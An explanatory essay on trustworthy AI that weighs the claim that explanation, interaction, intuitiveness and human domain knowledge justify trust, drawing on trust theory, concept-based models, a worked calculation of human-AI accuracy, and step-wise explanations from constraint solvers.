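# Trustworthy AI through Explanation, Interaction and Human Domain Knowledge

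## The claim and its terms

Trustworthy AI is a field of research and policy concerned with artificial intelligence that people can safely depend on. It grew as programs that learn from data spread into medicine, lending and transport, where a wrong output can do harm and even the program's developers often cannot explain it. Andreas Holzinger's *The Next Frontier* (2021) includes security, privacy, fairness, accountability and environmental well-being among the field's dimensions, and ranks robustness and explainability above the rest.

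Mateja Jamnik, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Cambridge, argued in an invited conference talk, *How Can We Make Trustworthy AI?* (2023), that building trust in AI requires intuitiveness, interaction, explainability and the inclusion of human domain knowledge. Some of the techniques she had in mind help people understand solutions that machines produce, and others let machines use human knowledge when they reason and learn.

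Jamnik also gave a seminar in Cambridge that October. Its abstract, *How can we make trustworthy AI?* (2023), is nearly the same as the conference abstract, with two important changes. It lists "adaptability" instead of "interaction". A person interacts with a program by asking a question, changing an input or overruling a step, whereas a program can adapt to its user without the user noticing, much as a phone keyboard picks up someone's spelling. Jamnik also changed the question she sets out to answer from how we can trust AI systems to how we can make them trustworthy. These questions differ because good advertising could lead people to trust a system that isn't trustworthy.

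Only the abstracts are in print, and they neither define the ingredients nor explain how any of them leads to trust. Readers have to piece the argument together from the papers of Jamnik's group and of others who argue alike. On intuitiveness, Jamnik and Cheng argue in *Endowing machines with the expert human ability to select representations* that efficient collaboration requires computers to present information in a form that people understand. The group's project page, *how to rerepresent it*, contrasts a sat-nav, which can only give elementary spatial commands, with a person who gives directions by landmarks that both parties know. On explainability and interaction, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero, Jamnik and colleagues argue in *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) that a model gains users' trust by reaching its answer through properties named in human terms, because people can then read the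 reasons and an expert can correct a mistaken one. Ute Schmid (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that people need to be able to correct AI systems as well as understand them. Holzinger is more guarded about domain knowledge, writing that a human expert can contribute it "sometimes, of course not always".

Taken literally, "essential" is too strong. People rightly trust lifts and pocket calculators without any explanation, because those machines have a long record of working. The claim is more plausible for systems that lack such a record or whose mistakes are hard to see. Even for those systems, it needs evidence that explanation, interaction and human domain knowledge raise people's trust, and separate evidence that the extra trust goes to systems that deserve it.

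### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Suppose a doctor photographs a mole and runs the picture through a program that labels it "benign" or "malignant". Her *trust* in the program is her willingness to depend on it when an error could do harm, such as a missed cancer or a needless operation. The program's *trustworthiness* is how fit it actually is for her to depend on in that task. Either can exist without the other, because only trustworthiness is a property of the program.

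Trustworthiness only makes sense relative to a stated task. Schmid gives the example of a model that is right 99% of the time. One wrong picture in a hundred does not matter to someone searching for pictures of cats, but a diagnostic program that missed a disease in one case out of a hundred would be intolerable.

*Warranted trust* is trust that exists because the system is trustworthy and would fall if the system were not. A doctor who has compared the program's answers with two hundred laboratory results, and who would stop using it if its answers became less accurate, has warranted trust. A colleague who trusts the program because the hospital paid a lot for it does not, even if the program is excellent. Schmid contrasts "justified" with "blind" trust, and *Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks* (Bettina Finzel, 2025) also makes justified trust the aim. Schmid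 also warns, in a point that bears directly on Jamnik's claim, that the mere availability of an explanation may lead people to adopt a system's decisions without reflection.

*Reliance* means acting on a system's output. Researchers can observe it in records that show whether the doctor removed the mole. Because trust isn't visible, they usually ask about it in a questionnaire, which measures reported trust. Reliance and reported trust can differ. One doctor may follow a program she rates poorly because forty patients are waiting, while another may rate it highly and still send every mole to the laboratory. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong output.

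*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) describes a study in which participants fill in a trust scale and can also click on any property the model lists as detected to overrule it. A rise on the scale would not be a good result by itself, because the added trust may be unwarranted. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that letting people change a model's intermediate findings often increased their trust in it, and that this trust was sometimes misplaced.

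Technical papers sometimes conflate these quantities. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues write that they "quantify user trust" by measuring how accurate their model is after corrections. A program made the corrections using the dataset's labels, and no user took part. The result is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't measure anyone's willingness to depend on it. For the link to trust, they cite work by Max Shen whose subtitle begins "Interpretability is not necessary or sufficient".

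### Three sorts of reasoning system

A *reasoning system* is a program that derives conclusions from premises, rules or learned patterns. Three kinds matter here, corresponding roughly to the reasons for using AI that Schmid gives in the lecture slides *Trustworthy AI* (2024): some problems are too complex to solve efficiently by exact methods, some need valid inference from a body of knowledge, and some cannot be described explicitly.

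A constraint solver searches for an arrangement that breaks none of the rules it is given. For example, a hospital might need a rota in which no nurse works two nights running and every ward has a senior nurse on duty. The solver fills in shifts one at a time, and when it hits a conflict, it goes back and tries something else. An exhaustive search will either find a rota or prove that none exists. For very large problems, people often settle for heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to find a decent answer, with no guarantee of how close it is to the best one.

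A theorem prover starts from premises and applies fixed rules of logic until it reaches the statement someone wants to prove. For example, if no patient on drug A may take drug B, and this patient is on drug A, the prover can derive that this patient may not take drug B. Mathematicians use provers such as Isabelle and Lean for much longer chains of reasoning. Each step has to match a permitted rule, so the conclusion is certain if the premises are true. If the premises come from an outdated list of drug interactions, the prover can derive dangerous advice without making a logical error.

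The developers of a learned model supply examples instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples. Most current learned models are neural networks.

A neural network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, called weights, often millions of them. To train one on moles, developers collect photographs that specialists have already labelled. The network multiplies and adds the brightness values of a photograph's pixels through several layers and produces a number between 0 and 1, which the developers read as the probability of cancer. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are worthless. A loss function measures how far each output is from the specialist's label, and the training program calculates which small change to every weight would reduce the loss. It makes the changes and repeats the process many times.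 Holzinger gives the goal as minimizing the expected loss $E_{(x,y)\sim D}[L(x,y;\theta)]$, where $x$ is the photograph, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the weights and $D$ the source of the examples. The network may therefore do badly on photographs unlike those from $D$, such as ones taken with a different camera. Because the loss depends only on the answer, training rewards a right answer equally whether the reason for it is good or bad.

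Builders can combine the three sorts. Jamnik told Starreveld (2025), in *Bringing mathematical intuition into AI models*, that large language models, which are neural networks trained on text, can do a lot of informal mathematics but, unlike rule-based systems, cannot guarantee that it is correct. Her recent work is on neurosymbolic systems, which combine learning with symbolic rules. In one such system, a language model translates informal mathematics into a formal language that a prover can process.

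### Explanations, concepts and corrections

*Domain knowledge* is expert knowledge of a field that someone has given to a machine as rules, concepts, proofs or corrections. For example, a doctor might supply the rule that a mole needs a biopsy if it has changed shape. A *representation* is the notation or diagram someone uses to state and solve a problem. The doctor could view the same mole as a photograph, a row of measurements or a sketch with the border marked.

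An *explanation* is information given to a person about why a system reached its output. Finzel separates "why" and "how" questions from "what" questions. "Rain" answers what is falling from the sky, while an account of clouds and gravity explains why it falls. Similarly, a system that outputs "malignant" gives an explanation when it adds "because the border is irregular".

A *faithful explanation* is true of the process that produced the output, and Schmid points out that nothing guarantees an explanation is faithful. The network might have responded to the colour of the surrounding skin while a separate explanation program highlighted the border. She compares this with people, who often lack access to their own motives and offer whatever reason seems plausible. An unfaithful explanation can be worse for the doctor than none, because it describes sound medical reasoning that never took place.

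Faithful explanations are especially useful for exposing a *shortcut*, a pattern that yields right answers in the training data for the wrong reason. Schmid describes a set of photographs in which some of the horse pictures carried a source reference, such as a website's name. A model could learn to report a horse whenever the text appeared and still score well on those photographs. Highlighting the pixels that drove the output would show that the model relied on the text.

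A *concept* is a property with a human name, such as "has a red wing" or "has an irregular border", that a model predicts as a step towards its answer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025), which Jamnik also co-authored, defines the term precisely. People can share the notion of "red" because they agree on which objects the word describes and which word describes those objects. Formally, a concept pairs a set of descriptions $T$ with a set of objects $M$, where $M$ contains exactly the objects that satisfy every description in $T$, and $T$ contains exactly the descriptions that are true of every object in $M$.

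They also define interpretability relative to the user. Let $m$ be the model, $h$ the user's own way of reasoning and $\tau$ a translation from the model's terms into hers. The model is interpretable to her if $\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$ for every input $x$. This means she gets the same answer whether she translates the model's output or translates the input and works out the answer herself. Checking this directly is infeasible for raw images, since even 100 black-or-white pixels allow about $10^{30}$ different images. This is one reason the group prefers models whose predictions pass through a small number of concepts. The definition requires agreement but not correctness, so a doctor and a program that use the same mistaken rule to judge moles still satisfy it.

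Concepts also let people correct the program. If it reports a regular border and the doctor can see that the border is ragged, she changes that entry and the program recomputes its diagnosis. Researchers call this an intervention, and it changes the answer for one patient but not the program's weights. *Explanatory interactive learning* goes further by training the model on a person's corrections to its explanations as well as its answers. The doctor might tell the program that "malignant" was right but that it should have ignored the ruler beside the mole, and the next round of training would penalise attention to rulers.

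Such corrections take experts' time, so many researchers replace the expert with a *simulated user*, a program that supplies the feedback a perfect or imperfect person would give. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) observes that concept-based systems typically assume a perfect user, or "oracle", who is always correct and confident.

### What each kind of evidence can show

An argument can show that a conclusion follows from its premises. In this subject the premises usually include a claim about people, for instance that a doctor who sees the program's concepts will notice when one is wrong, and reasoning alone cannot establish such a claim. A working demonstration shows that someone can build the system, but not how often it works on problems its builders did not choose or whether it helps anyone.

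Benchmarks with simulated users are good for comparing methods because every model gets the same data and the same corrections. Researchers can also repeat the whole run; Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used five random starting points for each result. They also gave their models deliberately wrong corrections to measure the damage. A benchmark measures the effect feedback would have if somebody supplied it. A real doctor may not spot the wrong concept, and her mistakes will probably cluster on the ambiguous moles, where the program is also weakest. Tests of whether an explanation is faithful also need no users. They can rule out an explanation as a basis for warranted trust, but they don't measure how people will respond to it.

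Researchers need human participants for that. In a controlled experiment, they randomly assign participants to see explanations or not, so a difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce is an effect of the explanations. Holzinger notes that randomisation permits such causal tests even where knowledge of the domain is limited. Experimenters can also measure overreliance directly by including cases that the system gets wrong. However, a volunteer who loses nothing by a wrong answer is barely trusting the system in the sense defined above, and an effect found with volunteers may not carry over to a clinic.

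Field studies follow professionals through their ordinary work, with real patients, time pressure and habits that form over months. They can show that doctors ignore an explanation panel entirely, which a laboratory task that puts the panel in front of everyone might never reveal. But causes are hard to establish in the field. A hospital that adopts a diagnostic program often changes its staffing or referral rules in the same year, and without a comparison group, researchers can't tell how much of any improvement came from the program, let alone from its explanations.

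## Arguments that the four ingredients justify trust

Evidence can support Jamnik's claim only if there is reason to expect intuitiveness, interaction, explainability and domain knowledge to affect trust. Theories of trust from management, engineering psychology and AI give such reasons.

### Theories of trust

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. In this model, people judge someone's trustworthiness by three qualities: ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person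 finds acceptable. Someone can have one without the others. A mentor may be skilled and honest but have no attachment to a junior colleague, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake to him. Predictability isn't enough for trust either, since people won't risk bringing bad news to a boss who always punishes them for it.

Ability is easier to attribute to a machine than benevolence. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) accept that it is often inappropriate to call a machine benevolent or malevolent, but argue that trust in a machine still depends on its competence, on how well people understand it, and on "directability", the user's power to step in when something goes wrong. They say users judge competence by watching the system over time, gain understanding from explanations, and direct the system by teaching it.

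Lee and See's *Trust in automation* describes three bases for trust in machines: performance, process and purpose. For a program that classifies moles, performance is its record on past patients, process is how its algorithm works and whether that suits the case, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. Trust that has only one basis tends to be fragile. Lee and See also report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged operators' trust more than a large constant one, and that people relied on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. These findings suggest that understanding a system's errors matters as well as counting them.

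Lee and See's main concern is calibration, the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a malfunctioning navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Trust can also match a system's average capability but lack what Lee and See call specificity, as when a doctor trusts her program equally on sharp and blurred photographs instead of adjusting her trust to its capability in each case. They advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

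Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that trusting an AI system always means trusting it to keep some contract, such as "accurate on adult skin" or "does not discriminate by race", and that researchers should state which one they mean. Warranted trust, they write, can be intrinsic or extrinsic. *Intrinsic* trust comes from seeing how a system reasons and finding that it matches one's own idea of good reasoning, as when a doctor backs her advice with respectable studies. *Extrinsic* trust comes from observed behaviour, such as a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses.

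Explanation can build intrinsic trust, but only if the user understands the system's true reasoning and already has some idea of what good reasoning in the task looks like. A patient who knows nothing about moles gains no intrinsic trust from even the simplest decision procedure. Explainability therefore depends on the user's domain knowledge as well as the machine's.

Jacovi and colleagues also show how an explanation could make a poor model useful. Suppose a program is right on 90% of close-up photographs and 10% of distant ones, and a clinic takes equal numbers of each. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin flip. A doctor who learns of this pattern from an explanation can still trust the program on close-ups. To check whether such trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust before and after making the model better or worse. If their trust doesn't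 change, it came from something other than the model's quality, such as an attractive screen.

### How people explain things to each other

Tim Miller, a computer scientist and one of Jacovi's co-authors, thought that AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. For *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He found that explanations are contrastive, meaning that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. A doctor who asks "why malignant?" probably means "why malignant rather than benign?", and the alternative, benign, is called the foil. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that this makes the question easier to answer, because the explainer only has to find what differs between the two cases.

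*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) argues that the foil should reflect the person's own reasoning. If a doctor suspects a harmless keratosis and the program's answer is melanoma, explaining why the lesion isn't a wart will not help her. The paper distinguishes contrastive explanations from counterfactual ones, which describe the smallest change to the input that would change the output. The two are nearly the same when there are only two possible answers.

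Miller also found that people rarely want the complete cause of an event. They are content with one or two causes, which the explainer selects under the influence of cognitive biases. They prefer causes to probabilities, so "most moles like this are malignant" satisfies them less than an account of why such moles are malignant. Finally, explanation is a social process in which one person passes knowledge to another, usually in conversation, and adapts it to what she thinks the other person believes. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) infers that explainable systems need to be interactive.

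These findings describe what people look for and offer in explanations, but they don't establish that people who get such explanations make better decisions. Selection in particular can mislead, because an explainer who leaves out awkward causes will sound more convincing than one who includes them.

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, argue for interaction in more detail. A medical student and a patient need different explanations of the same disease, and a system that gives everyone one fixed explanation can't serve both. Sokol and Flach think it is easier to let users steer the explanation than to model in advance what each user knows, which is difficult. They stress that users must be able to change the explanation's content, not just adjust its charts.

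Their own system, Glass-Box, explains loan decisions by voice or typed chat. It uses a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants by a series of questions about such things as income and existing debts until each reaches an endpoint, or leaf, marked "good" or "bad" credit. When a rejected applicant asks "why?", Glass-Box returns the leaf with the opposite result that would require the fewest changes to her details. In one example, it tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned more than £1,000 instead of £750. When she asks what she could do apart from changing her income or type of employment, it answers that paying back her two existing loans would be enough. She can also insist that the explanation include a particular detail, ask "what if?" about a change she proposes, or ask whether the decision was fair. To assess fairness, Glass-Box checks whether changing a protected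 characteristic would have changed the result.

Sokol and Flach showed Glass-Box to researchers at a conference and to the public at a festival, and used the feedback to draw up design advice. They did not measure trust or the quality of anyone's decisions. They warn that someone who can question a model without limit may learn enough to copy or game it. They also warn that the tree isn't a causal model, so its answers describe what would change the prediction, which may not make the applicant more likely to repay.

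### One argument for each ingredient

With these materials it is possible to state why each of Jamnik's ingredients might lead to warranted trust. The argument for explainability is:

1. A faithful explanation gives a person the reasons behind a system's answer.
2. Wrong answers rest on bad reasons more often than right answers do.
3. People who see bad reasons recognise them and reject the answer.
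4. Therefore, people who see faithful explanations trust the system more when it is right than when it is wrong.

The argument assumes that people recognise bad reasons and act on what they notice, and this premise needs evidence from people. A doctor might glance at the explanation, feel reassured that there is one, and move on. The explanation may also be unfaithful, in which case she never sees the system's real reasons.

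Intuitiveness matters because a person can't check what she can't follow:

1. A person can check reasoning only if she can follow it with the time and skill she has.
2. People follow reasoning more easily in a familiar form, such as a contrast with the answer they expected.
3. When reasoning is easier to follow, people check it more thoroughly.
4. Therefore, an intuitive presentation ties people's trust more closely to the quality of the reasoning.

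This argument's premise that ease leads to checking is doubtful, because ease could just as well lead to acceptance. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. They also cite work in which cool colours and a balanced layout induced trust, although neither is related to how well a system works.

For interaction, the argument draws on Sokol and Flach and on Teso and Kersting:

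1. No fixed explanation answers every person's question, and no system avoids every mistake.
2. An interactive system lets a person ask about the case that worries her and correct what is wrong.
3. People ask questions that expose errors, and their corrections are mostly right.
4. Therefore, interaction improves the system's answers and gives people better grounds for trusting them.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about people's questions and corrections. That premise may hold for a specialist with time to spare, but the Glass-Box applicant wants a loan, so she will ask how to get one and has no reason to look for flaws that don't affect her.

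Domain knowledge differs from the other ingredients in that it acts on the system first and on the user's trust afterwards:

1. Many patterns fit the training data, and some of them are shortcuts that will fail in use.
2. Experts know that some of these patterns are irrelevant to the task.
3. A system that has this knowledge makes fewer mistakes in use.
4. People trust the system because it makes fewer mistakes.
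5. Therefore, domain knowledge produces warranted trust.

Even if benchmarks show that human domain knowledge reduces a program's mistakes, we need evidence from people to show that their trust responds to the improvement. If patients trust a program because its brochure mentions dermatologists, they would still trust it after learning that the dermatologists' rules had made it worse.

Even if every premise is true, these arguments establish only that the ingredients help, since the extrinsic route to warranted trust stays open.

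### When accepting more answers helps

In all four arguments the important step is from trusting a system to trusting it at the right times. A small calculation shows how much depends on that step. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases and a person working alone is right in 70%, whether or not the AI is right in the same case. She sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or uses her own. Let $r_1$ be the share of right AI answers she accepts and $r_0$ the share of wrong ones, which measures her overreliance. Their joint accuracy is

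$$A = 0.8\,[r_1 + 0.7(1-r_1)] + 0.2\,[0.7(1-r_0)].$$

The first part covers the cases in which the AI is right: she succeeds if she accepts its answer, and 70% of the time if she doesn't. In the remaining cases the AI is wrong, and she can succeed only by rejecting its answer and being right herself. Multiplying out gives

$$A = 0.70 + 0.24\,r_1 - 0.14\,r_0.$$

| Right answers accepted ($r_1$) | Wrong answers accepted ($r_0$) | Joint accuracy |
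|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | about 85% |
| 50% | 90% | about 69% |

If she accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate $r$, joint accuracy is $0.70 + 0.10r$. It rises as she accepts more answers but never passes 80%, the AI's accuracy on its own. An explanation that only makes her more willing to accept answers can therefore raise joint accuracy from 75% to 79%, still below the AI's 80%. An explanation that helps her tell right answers from wrong ones can raise it to 85%. If explanations are more persuasive when the answer is wrong, she may do worse than with no AI at all. Lee and See make the more general point that appropriate trust can lead a person and a machine to outperform either alone.

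The calculation assumes that the person is as accurate on the cases the AI gets wrong as on the rest, which is optimistic if both find the same cases hard. Suppose she is right in only 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong and 77.5% of the others, which keeps her overall accuracy at 70%. If she accepts 90% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, their combined accuracy is about 82%, and the advantage over the AI alone falls by about half.

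### Objections and replies

The philosopher Alex John London argues that tested accuracy can justify using a system without an explanation. Medicine has many precedents, such as aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, London's view is that extrinsic trust, which is based on a system's observed performance, is enough.

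One reply is that a test supports trust only if the test is trustworthy. According to Jacovi and colleagues, this requires correct labels, test cases like those the system will handle, little change in those cases over time, and a measure of success that matches the contract. An explanation may expose a shortcut that a test misses because the test set contains the same shortcut. Another reply is that an accuracy figure is the same for every patient, so a doctor can't use it to decide which answers to reject. This supports the case for explanation only if explanations help her decide. If they don't, the calculation supports London's position, since a doctor who overrules the AI indiscriminately brings accuracy below the AI's 80%. His objection refutes the claim that explanation is always essential, but it doesn't rule out a need for explanation where good tests are unavailable or where people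 can pick out errors.

Mark Ryan, who writes on AI ethics, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The theory of Mayer and colleagues partly supports him, because it restricts trust to parties that the truster perceives as acting with volition, and a mole classifier has no will to help or harm the doctor. Jacovi and colleagues partly concede the point. They apply "trust" to AI only when the user attributes intent to it, and accept that trust in other automation can count as reliance.

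Someone who agrees with Ryan can restate Jamnik's claim as one about when people are right to rely on AI. Most of the evidence would apply to the restated claim in the same way, because a doctor who relies on a wrong diagnosis harms her patient whether or not we call her attitude trust. The objection is still useful in practice because it directs questions about benevolence and integrity to people, who can have those qualities. Jacovi and colleagues chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. A hospital can ask whether a developer reports faults honestly, which it can't learn from an explanation of a single diagnosis.

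Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, accepts that people need to understand the systems they use but rejects the practice of explaining opaque ones. As Miller (2023) reports in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, she argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models, which have a small number of features that combine in simple ways. Her objection applies less to Jamnik's work than to the common practice of explaining opaque models, since Jamnik's group tries to build the reasons into its concept-based models.

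The usual worry is that simpler models are less accurate. Lee and See anticipated this trade-off and thought a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be better because people rely on it more appropriately. The calculation supports this. Suppose an interpretable model is right in only 75% of cases, and the user accepts 90% of its right answers but only 30% of its wrong ones. Joint accuracy is then 85%, compared with 79% when she uses the 80% model and accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. Whether people do catch more errors with interpretable models is an empirical question. Miller doubts that interpretability amounts to decision support, since the user still has to work out the options and weigh them herself.

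Miller's objection goes further. Much work on explainable AI starts from his earlier review, but he now argues that systems should often stop giving recommendations. He asks readers to imagine two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always says what the right decision is and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you propose and gives you the evidence for and against it. At one of his talks, only three people out of more than a hundred preferred Bluster, yet most explainable AI works like Bluster. Even a contrastive explanation is a kind of persuasion when it gives only reasons for the machine's answer and against the alternatives.

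Miller calls the alternative evaluative AI. In his example, a program for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three without ranking them. The doctor picks one to examine, say basal cell carcinoma. The program lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor then examines another condition or decides. Miller bases the design on research into how experts think, including a study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

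Miller acknowledges that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. The method also takes more effort, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Miller therefore reserves it for important, infrequent decisions for which a person is accountable. He still regards it as explainable AI. His proposal supports Jamnik's claims about interaction and human knowledge but casts doubt on explanations that justify an answer the machine has already given.

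*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people made more accurate decisions with evidence for and against each option than with recommendations. They also relied on the AI less, but rejected slightly more of its right answers. In the worked example, the person is right 70% of the time without the AI, so rejecting a right answer loses 0.3 correct decisions on average and rejecting a wrong one gains 0.7. But the AI gives four right answers for every wrong one, so each percentage point off $r_1$, the acceptance rate for right answers, lowers joint accuracy by 0.24 points, while each point off $r_0$, the rate for wrong answers, raises it by 0.14. A method that lowers both rates would therefore improve joint accuracy only if $r_0$ fell by more than about 1.7 times as much as $r_1$.

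## Demonstrations of solvers that explain their solutions

The argument for explainability requires reasons that people can follow. Constraint solvers should be able to supply them, because people wrote the rules that the solvers apply. But a solver may combine hundreds of rules and discard thousands of partial rotas before it gives one nurse the night shift on Tuesday, and a full record of that work would be too long to help anyone. Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020) developed a way to turn a solver's answer into a sequence of steps that a person can check, in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*. They hoped this would help people trust the solver.

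### From an answer to small steps

Consider a puzzle in which $x$, $y$ and $z$ each take the value 1, 2 or 3, subject to three constraints:

- $x$, $y$ and $z$ are all different.
- $x$ is less than $y$.
- $y$ is not 3.

If $y$ were 1, $x$ would have to be less than 1, which is impossible, so $y$ is not 1. It isn't 3 either, so $y = 2$. Then $x$ must be less than 2, so $x = 1$, which leaves $z = 3$.

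Bogaerts and colleagues write each such step as $E \wedge S \Rightarrow N$, where $E$ contains facts from earlier steps, $S$ contains constraints and $N$ contains the new facts. In the last step here, $E$ is "$x = 1$ and $y = 2$", $S$ is "all different" and $N$ is "$z = 3$".

To find a step, the program assumes the opposite of the fact it has to explain and looks for a *minimal unsatisfiable subset*, a set of statements that cannot all be true together but could be if any one of them were removed. For example, to explain why $y$ is not 1, the program assumes "$y = 1$", which forms such a set with "$x$ is less than $y$". It then drops the assumption, and the remaining statement is the reason why $y$ is not 1. Because the set is minimal, the explanation contains no irrelevant constraints.

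A program could also explain $z = 3$ in a single step, but the step would need all three constraints at once. To see this, leave out one constraint at a time:

| Constraint left out | Values that satisfy the other two |
|---|---|
| All different | $x=1,\ y=2,\ z=1$ |
| $x$ is less than $y$ | $x=3,\ y=1,\ z=2$ |
| $y$ is not 3 | $x=1,\ y=3,\ z=2$ |

In every row, $z$ differs from 3, so no two of the constraints are enough to prove $z = 3$. A reader of the single step has to consider three constraints at once, while each of the four small steps uses only one.

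### The cheapest next step

There are usually many possible steps, so the program needs a measure of how hard each one is to follow. Bogaerts and colleagues use a cost function. Its basic part charges 5 for each constraint and 1 for each earlier fact:

$$\text{cost} = 5|S| + |E|.$$

The program works out the cheapest explanation it can find for every fact still unexplained, takes the cheapest of these as the next step, and repeats the search with the new fact added. Suppose it has to explain $y \neq 1$ and the three values. The costs then change as follows:

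| Fact to explain | At the start | Once $y \neq 1$ is established | Once $y = 2$ is established | Once $x = 1$ is established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y \neq 1$ | **5** | | | |
| $y = 2$ | 10 | **6** | | |
| $x = 1$ | 10 | 10 | **6** | |
| $z = 3$ | 15 | 15 | 11 | **7** |

The bold figures mark the steps the program takes. The cost of explaining $z = 3$ falls from 15 at the start to 7 at the end, because by then two facts can replace two constraints.

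The four steps have a total difficulty score of 24, higher than that of the single large step, so a program that minimised the total would choose the large one. Bogaerts and colleagues suggest judging a sequence by the average score of its steps or by the score of its hardest step. They acknowledge that the hardest step's score ignores how many hard steps there are, and that splitting trivial steps into even smaller ones lowers the average. Choosing the easiest step each time doesn't guarantee the best sequence on either measure, but there are too many sequences to compare them all.

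They tested the method on ten logic grid puzzles, in which the solver matches, for instance, diners with their pasta, sauce and price. The hardest puzzle came from someone who had got stuck and wondered whether it was correct. For these puzzles, the cost function adds 100 for each clue a step uses, so the program first makes the deductions that need no clue, such as that Angie's sauce can't also be Elisa's. The explanations had 110 to 122 steps for nine of the puzzles and 83 for the hardest. The average step used fewer than two earlier facts, and no step combined two clues.

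Some steps remain hard to follow even when they contain nothing superfluous. In the hardest puzzle, one clue is that the person who ordered rotini paid either 8 dollars more or 8 dollars less than Damon. Together with three earlier facts, this implies that the farfalle did not cost 8 dollars. To show why, the program adds a *nested explanation*, a short proof by contradiction. If the farfalle did cost 8 dollars, then Damon didn't pay 8 dollars, because he didn't eat farfalle. The farfalle also wouldn't cost 16 dollars, and neither the capellini nor the tagliolini does, so the rotini must. But then the clue implies that Damon paid 8 dollars, which is a contradiction. The program found a nested explanation for every step that combined a clue with other rules, and these explanations averaged two to four steps, depending on the puzzle.

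Bogaerts and colleagues evaluated the explanations by counting steps, facts and costs rather than by asking readers. The program was also too slow for interactive use, taking 15 minutes to a few hours per puzzle.

In *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023) made finding explanations much faster and guaranteed that each step is the simplest available. To explain $z = 3$ from the start in the small puzzle, the program assumes that $z$ is not 3 and looks for values that satisfy this assumption and as many constraints as possible. It might find $x=1$, $y=2$, $z=1$, which violates only "all different", so every explanation of $z = 3$ must use that constraint. The program adds the constraint to the explanation and searches again. After two more rounds, it has added the other two constraints and no values satisfy the assumption and all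 three constraints, so the explanation is complete.

In larger puzzles, the values often violate several constraints, and the explanation must include at least one of them. The program then picks the lowest-weight selection that meets all the requirements found so far. If that selection is contradictory, it is the lowest-weight explanation, since any selection with a lower weight would fail one of the requirements.

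With this method, the same ten puzzles took between 23 seconds and just under five minutes. Gamba and colleagues also ran it on 403 puzzles, including many Sudokus, and it fully explained 311 of them within an hour each. Each step in those 311 puzzles took 0.45 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a tutoring program. For the other 92, it had explained about half the facts on average when time ran out. The explanations are optimal only according to the cost function, and Gamba and colleagues say that how best to measure understandability is an open question.

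### What the steps can and cannot reveal

The method works with any solver because it ignores how the solver found its answer. Strictly speaking, its explanations are therefore not faithful to the solver's process. This matters less than it would with a neural network, because each step of the explanation is a valid deduction, and anyone who checks every step has verified that the answer follows from the constraints.

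The constraints themselves can still be wrong or incomplete. If someone typed "at most two nurses" where the ward needs at least two, a reader may notice the mistake when a step cites that rule. But if nobody entered a nurse's holiday, every step can be valid and the rota still useless, because explanations cite only constraints that were entered.

Explanations may be more useful when the solver reports that no solution exists. A ward manager who gets this answer has to decide which request to refuse, or find the mistake in her rules. *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues, 2025) explains why there is no solution by using the solver's own proof. Because solvers have sometimes given wrong answers, some write a proof as they work so that another program can check it. These proofs are hard for people to read because they contain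 long either-or statements and extra variables that mean nothing to the user, which the modelling software added when it broke her constraints into simpler ones.

Bleukx and colleagues remove the steps about extra variables and replace the simplified constraints with the user's own. They then discard whatever the conclusion doesn't need and keep only the steps that narrow the values of a single variable. The program can also shorten the list of reasons for each remaining step by searching for a minimal unsatisfiable subset.

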